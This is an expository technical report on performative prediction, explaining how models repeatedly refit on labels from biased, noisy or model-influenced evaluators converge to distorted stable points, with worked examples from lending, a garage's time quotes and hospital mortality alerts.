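# What repeatedly refit models converge to when their labels come from fallible evaluators

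## What the convergence theorems prove and which labels they assume

The standard theory of predictive models assumes that the population stays the same whichever model is in use. This assumption can fail when a bank scores loan applicants for their risk of default. Applicants learn that a high card balance hurts their score and pay it down before applying. Customers with poor scores pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. A year later, the bank fits a new model to the changed data, and applicants start responding to that model.

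In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so makes itself less accurate. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast (history recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They studied what happens when an institution repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and fits the next model to them. They call this repeated risk minimization; this report calls it refitting.

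The main convergence theorem gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges. It defines a model's success by how well it fits the labels in the data, which may come from a loan officer, a repayment ledger, a program or another model. If that evaluator is wrong, refitting may converge just as reliably, but to a different model than it would with correct labels.

### The bank's problem in symbols

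Here x denotes an applicant's features, y denotes the target label that the bank wants to predict (whether the applicant actually defaults), and θ denotes the numbers that define a model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and labels after the bank deploys model θ. This distribution depends only on θ, not on which models the bank deployed before.

A loss function scores how badly a model predicts a single case. The performative risk of a model θ is its average loss on D(θ), the data that result from deploying it. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point, which need not be the performative optimum, is a model that has the lowest average loss of all models on the data its own deployment produces, so refitting on those data returns the same model.

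An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between the stable point and the performative optimum. A coin carries a mark x, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, while the actual chance of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is the part of the coin's bias that the model cannot influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Under squared loss, refitting replaces θ with μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model that starts from θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. A model at 0.33 overstates the coin's bias, but it also makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Its average loss is about 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point.

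A stable point need not be optimal even when every label is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by noting that an institution can predict well either by fitting current conditions or by steering the population toward conditions that are easier to predict. Refitting optimizes only for the fit to current conditions.

### The theorem and its proof

Whether refitting settles depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, bounds how far the data move per unit change in the model:

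W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The second quantity, γ, is the smallest curvature of the loss as a function of the model. A loss with γ above zero is γ-strongly convex and has a single minimum. The third, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss (its slope as the model changes) can change as a data point changes. A loss with such a limit is β-smooth.

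Let G(θ) be the model that the bank obtains by refitting on D(θ). Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues states that

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

for any two models θ and φ. If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting is a contraction: it brings any two models closer together by at least that factor. There is then exactly one stable point, and refitting reaches it from any start. With a factor of one half, ten rounds cut the remaining distance about a thousandfold.

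The original proof assumes smoothness in both the model and the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof that assumes smoothness only in the data. Their proof for two deployed models θ and φ is as follows.

1. On the data that φ induces, G(φ) is the best model, so the average gradient at G(φ) is zero. (If G(φ) lies at the edge of the permitted set of models, an inequality takes the place of the zero and the argument still works.)
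2. On the data that θ induces, the best model is G(θ). Call the distance between the two refits d. Because the loss curves upward at rate γ or more, the average gradient at G(φ) on these data is at least γd.
3. The model is G(φ) in both cases and only the data differ. Smoothness and sensitivity together limit the change in the gradient to β times ε‖θ − φ‖.
4. Hence γd ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about contractions, supplies the unique stable point and the convergence.

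For each condition they remove, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which refitting fails to converge. If the outcome is always 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, refitting replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1 no stable point exists, and above 1 θ diverges unless it starts exactly at the stable point. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, refitting can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the model's influence.

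*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) later extended the result from a single stable model to a stable probability distribution over models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) drops the requirement that the model's influence be small. Hardt considers outcomes whose average at features x is s(x) + b·h(x), where h(x) is the deployed model's prediction and b is the strength of its influence. The term s, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. Refitting with a penalty δ on large predictions produces (s + b·h)/(1 + δ) as the next model. Repeated refitting converges to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever |b| < 1 + δ, so a designer can make it converge even under very strong influence by raising the penalty. The limit is s divided by a positive constant, so it preserves the signal's ranking of cases but not their absolute scores.

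### Where the labels enter

D(θ) is a distribution over feature-label pairs. The proof depends on how far this distribution shifts when the model changes and on the curvature of the loss, but not on whether the labels are correct.

Suppose the bank's file holds a recorded label that may differ from the target label. A map then assigns to each model the distribution of features and recorded labels after deployment. The theorem applies to this map, with the map's sensitivity in place of ε. If the condition holds, refitting converges to a recorded stable point. The calculation does not use the target stable point, which refitting on target labels would have reached.

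In the coin example, suppose a clerk never looks at how the coin lands and writes "heads" for 90% of the coins marked +1 and 10% of those marked −1. The clerk's labels don't depend on the model, so their sensitivity is zero. Refitting converges to θ = 0.4 in a single round and stays there. No other θ fits the clerk's labels better. But under this model, a coin marked +1 lands heads 78% of the time, not the 90% the model predicts. The theorem's guarantee is strongest in this case, even though the labels contain no information about any individual toss.

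Collecting new data does not expose the mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest testing whether a model is stable by collecting data under current conditions, fitting the best model to them, and comparing the two models. They call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, because the data an institution sees there do not contradict its model. Their point applies to labels in general. With recorded labels, passing the test shows only that the model agrees with the evaluator. Larger samples do not expose the mistake either. Perdomo and colleagues show that with enough data per round, and a somewhat stricter limit on sensitivity, refitting gets arbitrarily close to the stable point of whatever distribution the samples come from.

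Whether the labels are correct matters when someone treats the loss as a measure of what the designer cares about. The same paper proves that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If a bank's labels are wrong, this bound limits how far its settled model is from the one that best predicts the recorded labels, but not how far it is from the one that best predicts defaults. The bank therefore can't use the bound alone to conclude that its model is nearly the best available.

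Hardt's theory has the same feature, which is easy to overlook because "stable signal" sounds desirable. In his example, a click depends 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and refitting eventually ranks items by quality. Now suppose that people also click on lurid thumbnails, to the same degree under every model. Because that habit doesn't depend on the model, it is part of s in his formula, along with quality, and refitting will preserve it. This conclusion is a short inference from the algebra.

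### Strategic classification and the label that never moves

Research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their features to get a better decision, includes a correct label in its definitions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects. The Contestant sees f and may change his features x at a cost. In the basic version, he does so when the change would turn a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2, the value of the better outcome. The Jury succeeds if f gives the changed features the label h(x), which a true classifier h gives the original features.

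Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a student's success, so an admissions office might use it. Parents might then buy books that nobody reads, which changes the applicant's features x but not the label h(x). When the Jury does not know h in advance, it can request labelled examples (x, h(x)) from the original population. These labels in effect come from an evaluator who never errs, ignores f, and sees the applicants before any gaming. More recent theory keeps this arrangement. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates a definition in which the Jury may use the target classifier h itself to design f.

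Perdomo and colleagues follow the convention in their credit simulation. They fit a logistic regression to ten features from a Kaggle data set of 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom defaulted. Borrowers can alter three of these features: how much of their credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they hold. In each round, borrowers shift these features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowers their predicted risk. The simulation then refits the model to the shifted features, using each borrower's original default label.

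Refitting converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. The theorem's condition was met only at ε = 0.01, so its threshold was stricter than necessary for these data. The simulation provides useful evidence about convergence but none about wrong labels, because all of its labels are correct.

Outside a simulation, nobody can reattach the original label. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that after deployment a bank sees its applicants' new features at once, but cannot easily see whether the changes altered their risk of default. They argue that a bank with a reliable automatic way of determining labels would not need the classifier. That slightly overstates the case, because a bank needs a prediction before it lends, even if repayment later supplies the label. But they are right that the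 remaining option is costly human labelling, possibly after years of waiting. They also know of no work that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the results. Most experiments in this field take their labels from a simulator, where they are correct by construction.

### How recorded labels depart from target labels

Labels can fail in several ways, and refitting responds differently to each.

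If the bank predicts how much it will lose on a loan, and its clerks' errors in recording that amount average to zero for every kind of applicant, then refitting under squared loss still finds the target stable point, given enough data. With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes can have an average effect that depends on the applicant. Suppose clerks record the wrong outcome for a randomly chosen 5% of loans. Applicants with a true default rate of 2% then show a recorded rate of 6.8%, while those with a true rate of 50% still show 50%.

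Systematic error leans one way or depends on the input. For example, a bank branch may list restructured loans as repaid, so that its customers' defaults are missing from its records. Collecting more loans from that branch makes the bank more confident in the wrong default rate. If the error adds the same constant to every label, the distances between distributions don't change, so neither does the sensitivity. Refitting then converges under the same guarantee as it would without the error, but to a point shifted by an amount that depends on the constant and the strength of the feedback.

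Model-dependent error changes with the deployed model. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's score while deciding whether a borrower who is three months behind counts as a default. If a high score changes the decision, the model has influenced its own training labels without influencing any borrower. This kind of error can also alter the sensitivity. In the coin example, if the clerk records heads with a probability halfway between the coin's actual chance of heads and the model's prediction, the factor by which each refit shrinks distances rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and convergence slows. Where the feedback is already strong, such deference to the model could make a system violate the theorem's condition.

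Labels can also be missing. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its decisions determine which cases have labels, a problem known as selective labels. Even if every recorded label is correct, the data are still misleading because they leave out everyone the bank turned away. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that existing analyses typically assume access to features and labels for the whole population.

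In a fifth situation, which can be mistaken for label failure, the model changes the real outcome and the evaluator records it correctly. The bank's higher interest rate, for example, does cause some customers to default. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend more on helping them. If the help works, a student whom the model flagged as high-risk graduates, and the label "graduated" is correct. Researchers call this outcome performativity when, as in these examples, the prediction affects the outcome but not the features. The target label itself then depends on the model, as described by D(θ), and the target stable point is a model whose predictions account for its own effects.

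Outcome performativity and model-dependent error can produce identical records. For example, two banks each have 100 borrowers of the same type, 8 of whom would default at the ordinary interest rate. At the first bank, the model's warning leads to a higher interest rate, and 12 default. At the second, the interest rate doesn't change and 8 default, but an officer who has seen the warning also records four late payers as defaults. Both banks' records show 12 defaults. A refitted model's prediction of 12% is correct at the first bank, but at the second it is one and a half times the true rate. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about those four borrowers that doesn't depend on the officer.

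## A worked example: refitting one number to a biased evaluator

Suppose a garage quotes every customer the same number of hours, θ, for an engine overhaul. Its mechanics know the quote and work more slowly when it is higher, so a job takes μ + εθ hours on average. With μ = 6 and ε = 0.4, each hour added to the quote adds 24 minutes to the average job. Every quarter, the manager resets the quote to the average of the hours on that quarter's job sheets, which is the number that minimizes squared error.

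If the sheets are accurate, each refit replaces θ with 6 + 0.4θ. A quote of 6 hours becomes 8.4, then 9.36, then 9.74, and approaches 10. At a quote of 10, jobs take 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 hours, and the quote stops changing. In general, this target stable point is μ/(1 − ε). Each refit multiplies the quote's distance from this point by ε, so the convergence theorem requires only that ε be below 1.

### A constant bias

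Now suppose a foreman fills in the sheets and adds b = 0.6 hours (36 minutes) to every job, because he counts the time spent moving cars around the yard. Each refit replaces θ with 6.6 + 0.4θ, and the quote settles at 11 hours.

An error of 0.6 hours has moved the quote by one hour. The error first raises the quote by 0.6 hours. The mechanics respond to the longer quote by taking 0.24 hours more, the next refit adds this to the quote, and the mechanics respond again. The increases of 0.6, 0.24, 0.096 and so on add up to 0.6/(1 − 0.4) = 1 hour. In general the quote moves by b/(1 − ε), so the same error would move it by six hours if ε were 0.9.

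An inspector who timed the jobs would find only part of the damage. At a quote of 11 hours, jobs take 10.4 hours, so the inspector would report that the quote is 0.6 hours too high. The other 0.4 hours are real working time that the mechanics would not have spent if the foreman had recorded the jobs correctly.

### An evaluator who leans on the model

Suppose the foreman now fills in the sheets from memory, with the quote printed at the top of each one. He writes down a figure between the true time and the quote, and still adds his 36 minutes:

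recorded hours = (1 − a)y + aθ + b

Here y is the true time and a, between 0 and 1, measures how far he leans on the quote. Averaging over jobs gives the next quote:

next θ = (1 − a)(μ + εθ) + aθ + b

At a stable point the next quote equals the current one. Collecting the terms in θ gives (1 − a)(1 − ε)θ = (1 − a)μ + b, and therefore

θ = μ/(1 − ε) + b/((1 − a)(1 − ε))

The first term is the target stable point, which does not depend on a. The second is the displacement, which leaning multiplies by 1/(1 − a). With b = 0.6, the results are as follows.

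| Lean a | Factor by which each refit shrinks distances | Stable quote | Average on the job sheets | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 11 | 11 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 12 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 20 | 20 | 14 |

If b is zero, leaning doesn't move the stable point, because at a quote of 10 the true average is also 10 and any mixture of the two is 10. Leaning only slows the approach, since each refit multiplies the remaining distance by a + (1 − a)ε instead of ε. Cutting the distance to 1% of its starting value takes about 5 refits without leaning, 13 at a = 0.5 and 75 at a = 0.9. For a garage that refits every quarter, 75 refits take almost 19 years. A manager who watched only the small changes from quarter to quarter might conclude much too early that the quote had settled.

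When a = 1, the foreman copies the quote, and the sheets contain no information about the work. If b is zero, every model is stable, and the garage keeps whatever quote it started with. If b is 0.6, the quote rises by 0.6 hours every quarter without limit, and the real jobs get longer too.

Whether the bias is multiplied depends on where it enters. In the formula above, the foreman adds 36 minutes after mixing the true time with the quote. He might instead misjudge the true time by 36 minutes and then mix that figure with the quote, recording (1 − a)(y + b) + aθ. Leaning on the quote then shrinks the bias by the same factor as it weakens the correction, so the quote settles at 11 for every a below 1. We therefore can't predict how far a model will drift just from how much evaluators defer to it.

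Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derive the same multiplier for models trained on data from the internet. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k more, as when some users let software tag their photos. Training can also make the model's outputs more biased than its data by up to δ. They prove that the total bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. If a is the model's share of new labels, k/(m + k), this limit is δ/(1 − a), which matches the garage's formula with ε = 0. When the model supplies 90% of new labels, one percentage point of added bias can grow to ten. This can happen even if no evaluator defers to the model, because mixing the model's labels with people's labels has the same effect as deference.

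In their illustration of where δ can come from, photos of female health workers give no clue to the person's job, and two thirds of the women are nurses while one third are doctors. A classifier that always outputs the most likely label tags all of them as nurses, and its tags then skew the next data set further. A model that outputs "nurse" at random two thirds of the time leaves the proportion unchanged. In one of their image-classification experiments, retraining on the newer data improved accuracy but increased bias, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

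### Two audits of the same model

At a = 0.9, the manager can check the quote of 20 hours against the job sheets or a stopwatch. The job sheets average 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.6 = 20 hours, which matches the quote, but the stopwatch times average 14 hours.

The check against the sheets could not have failed, because the quote and the sheets agree at every recorded stable point, whatever a and b are. The quote influences the mechanics and the foreman, and the foreman's sheets reproduce the quote, so the two are consistent with each other but both include the foreman's error.

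Leaning also makes the quote look more accurate than it is. Suppose true times have a standard deviation of 2 hours. At a = 0.9, the times on the sheets have a standard deviation only a tenth as large, 0.2 hours, so the quote's average squared error against the sheets is 0.04. Against the true times it is 40, of which 4 comes from ordinary variation and 36 from the six-hour error. If the foreman had started out not leaning at all and then moved to a = 0.9, the error measured by the garage would have fallen from 4 to 0.04 while the quote became much worse.

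Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, study firms in this position. Their main example is a healthcare company that trains each diagnostic model on diagnoses that doctors made with the previous model's help. The patient's true illness does not depend on the model, so ε is zero and all the feedback comes through the labels. They plot the quality of the doctors' assisted diagnoses against the quality of the model that assisted them. The next model is better if the doctors improve on the current model's answers and worse if they make them worse. Quality stops changing when the doctors' assisted diagnoses are only as good as the model's. They conclude that a company that never measures the true diagnoses cannot tell whether its models are continually improving or getting worse.

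In the garage, the same foreman can produce both patterns. Suppose the mechanics ignore the quote (ε = 0), a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. After one refit, a quote that is 10 hours too high becomes 9.6 hours too high, and a quote that is 1 hour too high becomes 1.5 hours too high. After many refits, both end up 6 hours too high. Sühr and colleagues' framework also allows several stable points of different quality, in which case the first model a firm deploys can determine where it ends up. In the garage this happens only if the foreman copies the quote exactly (a = 1 and b = 0). For any a below 1, the quote reaches the same stable point from any start.

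Sühr and colleagues tested how people respond to a model's suggestions with 1,408 participants, who each solved ten knapsack problems. The goal in these problems is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, and a computer can find the best answer. Participants improved on the suggestions at many levels of model quality. They also sometimes submitted answers worse than the suggestion, although comparing the two was fairly easy, and paying them for performance made no measurable difference. From these responses, the researchers estimate that repeated refitting would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. This extrapolation probably does not carry over to diagnosis, where a doctor cannot compare two answers by adding up their values.

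### A bound for any evaluator

Real evaluators rarely follow a formula with two constants, but a bound on their effect needs much less. Let T(θ) be the model that refitting on target labels would produce after deploying θ, and let R(θ) be the model that refitting on recorded labels produces. Suppose T is a contraction with factor η, so that it has a single target stable point θ*. Suppose also that R(θ) and T(θ) are never more than κ apart. Since T(θ*) = θ*, the triangle inequality gives

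‖R(θ) − θ*‖ ≤ ‖R(θ) − T(θ)‖ + ‖T(θ) − T(θ*)‖ ≤ κ + η‖θ − θ*‖

Each refit therefore multiplies the old distance by at most η and adds at most κ. After t refits from a starting model θ₀, the distance to θ* is at most

ηᵗ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + κ(1 + η + … + ηᵗ⁻¹)

As t grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches κ/(1 − η), so refitting on recorded labels ends within κ/(1 − η) of the target stable point.

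Valdrighi and colleagues prove this for a refitting method they designed for loans with missing labels. The proof does not depend on why the two updates differ, so it applies to any evaluator. It does not guarantee that refitting converges, since the model might keep moving within that distance of θ* forever. For the foreman with a constant bias, κ = 0.6 and η = 0.4, so the bound is one hour. The quote does move by one hour, so no tighter bound can hold for every evaluator.

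The bound is loose when η is close to 1, and it rules nothing out when κ/(1 − η) is as large as the range of models under consideration. Valdrighi and colleagues construct a lending example of the second case. A single refit on accepted applicants ends up at one end of the permitted range and a refit on all applicants at the other, even though the applicants do not react to the model.

When an evaluator leans on the model, κ must bound the evaluator's error for every model that refitting visits. Suppose the manager tests the foreman at a quote of 10, with a = 0.9. The true average is 10 and the sheets average 10.6, so the foreman appears to be off by 0.6 hours. Using κ = 0.6 gives a bound of one hour, but the quote will end up at 20, ten hours above the true average. The foreman's error grows as the quote rises, and reaches six hours at a quote of 20. Using κ = 6 gives the correct bound of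 6/0.6 = 10 hours. An evaluator who leans on the model does well when tested with an accurate one, because agreeing with an accurate model mostly means being right.

A variant of the proof can use the small error measured at 10. If R is itself a contraction with factor ρ, the distance between the recorded and target stable points is at most the error at θ* divided by 1 − ρ. Here that bound is 0.6/(1 − 0.94) = 10 hours. The manager can estimate ρ from past quotes, because each change in the quote is 0.94 times the previous one. Measuring the error at θ* is harder, because it requires true times collected under a quote that the garage may never have used.

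### The same amplification from a fitting procedure

The fitting procedure can also cause distortion, even when every label is correct. Stochastic gradient descent fits a model by adjusting it slightly after each data point, in the direction that reduces the error on that point. Engineers often cap the size of these adjustments, which is called clipping, to protect the privacy of people in the data or to keep training stable. *Clipped SGD Algorithms for Performative Prediction* (Li, Yemini and Wai, 2025) analyses what clipping does when the data shift after every adjustment.

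They show that clipped descent can settle away from the stable point. They prove an upper limit on this distance that is proportional to 1/(γ − εβ), where, as in the convergence theorem, γ is the curvature of the loss, β is its smoothness and ε is the sensitivity. They also construct examples in which the distance grows at that rate, so the clipping bias grows without limit as ε approaches γ/β, where the theorem's guarantee ends.

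Their proof uses a model with one number and squared loss, much like the garage. Suppose that, apart from the effect of the quote, 90% of overhauls take 5 hours and 10% take 15, which averages 6. The garage adjusts its quote slightly after every job, but counts any error larger than 1.8 hours as 1.8 hours. The long jobs then lose most of their influence, and at ε = 0.4 the quote settles near 8.67 hours instead of 10. The shortfall is 0.8/(1 − ε), which is 0.8 hours if the mechanics ignore the quote, 1.33 hours at ε = 0.4 and 8 hours at ε = 0.9. Feedback from the population amplifies a flaw in the fitting procedure just as it amplifies an evaluator's bias.

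Clipping bias is easier to repair. Li and colleagues adapt an algorithm called DiceSGD, which keeps a running total of what clipping removes and feeds it back into later adjustments. They prove that it converges to the stable point when the loss is strongly convex and the running total stays bounded. In their test on credit data, ordinary clipped descent stalled at a distance from the stable point, while DiceSGD kept approaching it. The repair depends on storing exactly what was clipped, and the garage has no such record of the foreman's errors.

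### Yes-or-no labels

With a yes-or-no label, an evaluator can err only by flipping it, and the effect depends on which labels he flips. Suppose a bank's clerks record the wrong outcome for a randomly chosen 10% of loans. Among borrowers with a true default risk of 0.02, the recorded risk is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the general formula. If p is the true risk, r₁ the share of defaults that clerks record as repaid, and r₀ the share of repaid loans that they record as defaults, the recorded risk is

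q = p(1 − r₁) + (1 − p)r₀

When both flip rates equal r, this simplifies to q − 0.5 = (1 − 2r)(p − 0.5). Symmetric flips pull every risk toward one half, but no risk crosses it as long as r is below one half. A bank that refuses only applicants more likely than not to default therefore makes the same decisions as with correct labels. With 10% flips, however, a bank that refuses everyone with a risk above 0.1 would turn away almost everybody, because even a borrower who is certain to repay has a recorded risk of 0.1.

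Refitting makes this worse when the bank sets interest rates by predicted risk. If higher rates make the true risk 0.012 + 0.4θ, where θ is the prediction, refitting on correct labels settles at 0.02. If random clerical errors flip 10% of the labels, regardless of outcome, each refit replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.8(0.012 + 0.4θ), which settles at about 0.16. Interest rates set for that prediction raise the true risk to about 0.076, almost four times what it would have been with correct labels.

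Class-dependent flips, where r₁ and r₀ differ, can move even a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the clerks never record a false default but miss 40% of real ones, perhaps because they list restructured loans as repaid. The recorded risk is then 0.6p, which exceeds 0.5 only when the true risk p exceeds about 0.83. Applicants whose true risk lies between 0.5 and 0.83 get loans that the bank meant to refuse.

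Cannings and colleagues show that input-dependent flips, whose rates vary with the applicant's features, leave the 0.5 threshold in place if, for every kind of applicant, the two rates are equal to each other and below one half. The order of applicants can still change. With 5% flips, a true risk of 0.2 becomes 0.23, and with 30% flips, a true risk of 0.1 becomes 0.34, so the safer borrower looks riskier. The threshold moves when the two rates differ for some kinds of applicants. If one branch misses 40% of defaults and the others miss none, the bank in effect refuses applicants whose true risk is above 0.83 at that branch and above 0.5 everywhere else.

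These results describe the best possible decision rule for the recorded labels, but a particular fitting method may not find it. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes, making up 90% and 10% of cases, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. With large samples, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines came close to the lowest possible error rate of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, which did best when the labels were correct, stayed clearly above that rate however much data it received. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites earlier work in which simple, typically linear, models did little better than random guessing after even mild symmetric flips.

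### Correcting for flips at a known rate

If the bank knows how often its clerks flip labels, it can reverse the effect on average. Solving the formula above for the true risk gives p = (q − r₀)/(1 − r₀ − r₁). For the recorded risk of 0.116, the true risk is (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.02.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, build the same correction into the loss function, so that it works for models with many features. With 10% symmetric flips, the corrected loss on a loan is

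(0.9 × loss on the recorded label − 0.1 × loss on the opposite label)/0.8

Averaged over the clerks' random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label, so a model that minimizes it is in effect fitting correct labels. The estimates are noisier, though, because the divisor 1 − r₀ − r₁ shrinks as flips become more common, and dividing by it magnifies chance variation in the data. They also propose a simpler correction that moves the decision threshold. For the clerks who miss 40% of defaults, the bank should refuse applicants with a recorded risk above 0.3, which corresponds to a true risk of 0.5. On one artificial data set, their methods classified over 88% of cases correctly after 40% of the training labels were randomly flipped.

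The correction is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the bank believes that its clerks flip 8% of labels when they actually flip 10%, it estimates the risk as (0.116 − 0.08)/0.84, or about 0.043, more than twice the true value. If it assumes 12%, it gets a negative probability. The bank cannot determine the flip rate from the recorded risk alone, because 0.116 is consistent with both a true risk of 0.02 and 10% flips, and a true risk of 0.116 and clerks who make no errors. Natarajan and colleagues assume known rates in their theory and tune them by cross-validation in their experiments. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), most existing methods need to know the rates or estimate them from correct labels or from several noisy labels per case.

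Researchers disagree about how serious this obstacle is. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, argue that the rates can be estimated from recorded labels. If some borrowers are certain to repay, any defaults on their records must be flips, so the lowest recorded risk equals r₀. This works only if such borrowers exist. If the safest borrowers have a true risk of 0.02, the method estimates r₀ as 0.116 instead of 0.1. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, in most problems of this kind, recorded labels do not determine the best decision rule when the rates are unknown. It makes an exception for problems in which the two classes are equally common, but this doesn't apply here because defaults and repayments are not equally common.

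Correctly measured error rates can become outdated when the evaluator relies on the model, because his errors change with its predictions. Suppose a loan officer records the truth in half of all cases, and in the other half records a default with whatever probability the model predicts. While the model predicts 0.02, he records 1% of repaid loans as defaults and 49% of defaults as repaid, and the bank measures both rates correctly. A later model then predicts 0.16 for the same borrowers, whose true risk is still 0.02. The recorded risk becomes 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.09. Correcting it with the old rates gives (0.09 − 0.01)/0.5 = 0.16, which matches the new model's prediction and is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.09.

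## Hospital risk models retrained on outcomes they influenced

Suppose an intensive care unit uses a model to predict which patients will die within two days. The model wrongly flags a patient who would have recovered. Her doctors trust the warning and move her to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, and she dies. The hospital records her death, so when it refits the model, the false alarm becomes an example of a patient the model should flag.

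Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulate this process in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* and explain why only false alarms can corrupt the data in this setting. If the model wrongly clears a patient who will die whatever the doctors do, he dies despite treatment, so the mistake shows in the record. A false alarm can also enter the record without harming anyone. A doctor who sees a sepsis warning might record sepsis for a patient with no infection, and the next model would learn from that diagnosis.

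*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a second paper by the same researchers, states the rule formally. Let y be 1 if the patient would die without the model's influence and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be the recorded label.

- If y = 1, then ŷ = 1.
- If y = 0 and the model flags the patient, then ŷ = 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0.
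- If y = 0 and the model does not flag the patient, then ŷ = 0.

The probability p is below 1 when doctors ignore some alarms or when some patients survive the change in care. The next model is

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[L(ŷ, f_θ(x))], with (x, ŷ) drawn from D(θₜ)

Here f_θ(x) is the predicted risk, L is the loss, and argmin picks the model with the lowest average loss. This is the refitting equation of Perdomo and colleagues with ŷ in place of y. The patients' features stay the same, so all the feedback comes through the labels.

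### Which risk the model should predict

The record is wrong in the sepsis example but accurate in the palliative care example, where the patient did die. Whether her death counts as a wrong label depends on what the hospital wants to predict. It might want the risk under usual care, which is the chance that a patient would die if the staff never saw the prediction, or the risk with the model in use, which includes the effects of any alarm.

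| What happens after the alarm | Recorded label | If the target is risk under usual care | If the target is risk with the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm; a doctor enters a wrong diagnosis | Positive | Wrong | Wrong |
| False alarm; doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies | Positive | Wrong | Correct |
| Correct alarm; treatment saves the patient | Negative | Wrong | Correct |
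| Correct alarm; the patient dies anyway | Positive | Correct | Correct |

Adam and colleagues treat the outcome without the model's influence as the true label, so in this section the target label y is the outcome under usual care. This suits a warning system, which should find patients who are in danger unless somebody acts. If the hospital instead predicted risk given that the model was in use, it would assign a low risk to patients whom the alarms reliably save, and staff who trusted that prediction might stop treating them.

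The two targets can differ widely. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which does not concern hospitals, a positive decision raises the probability of a positive outcome by 20% and a negative decision lowers it by 20%. The model starts out unbiased. After about 10,000 retraining steps, its predictions settle and match the outcomes that occur. However, they are about 0.2 too high for one group and too low by the same amount for the other, relative to the quantity the model originally predicted.

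Usual care at many hospitals already included simpler warning systems before they adopted machine learning. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluating a new model without accounting for these systems can produce paradoxical results. Even a hospital's first training set may therefore include patients whom an earlier warning saved.

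### Several stable points from one label rule

Consider a model flexible enough to predict the recorded death rate of each group of similar patients separately. The hospital refits it on large samples of new cases and flags every group with a predicted risk of at least 0.5. Let r be a group's true risk, meaning its risk under usual care. If the model doesn't flag the group, its recorded risk is r. If the model does, a share p of the patients who would have survived also become recorded deaths, and the recorded risk is

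r + (1 − r)p

If p = 0.4, a group with a true risk of 0.3 has a recorded risk of 0.3 when it isn't flagged and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 when it is. The next model therefore repeats whichever decision the previous model made.

With p = 0.4, a flagged group stays flagged if its recorded risk, 0.4 + 0.6r, is at least 0.5, so when r is at least 1/6. An unflagged group stays unflagged if r is below 1/2. Every group with a true risk between 1/6 and 1/2 keeps whatever status the first model gave it. Outside this range, the starting model doesn't matter. A wrongly flagged group with a true risk of 0.1 has a recorded risk of 0.46 and loses its flag at the next refit, while a group with a true risk above 1/2 gets a flag under any model.

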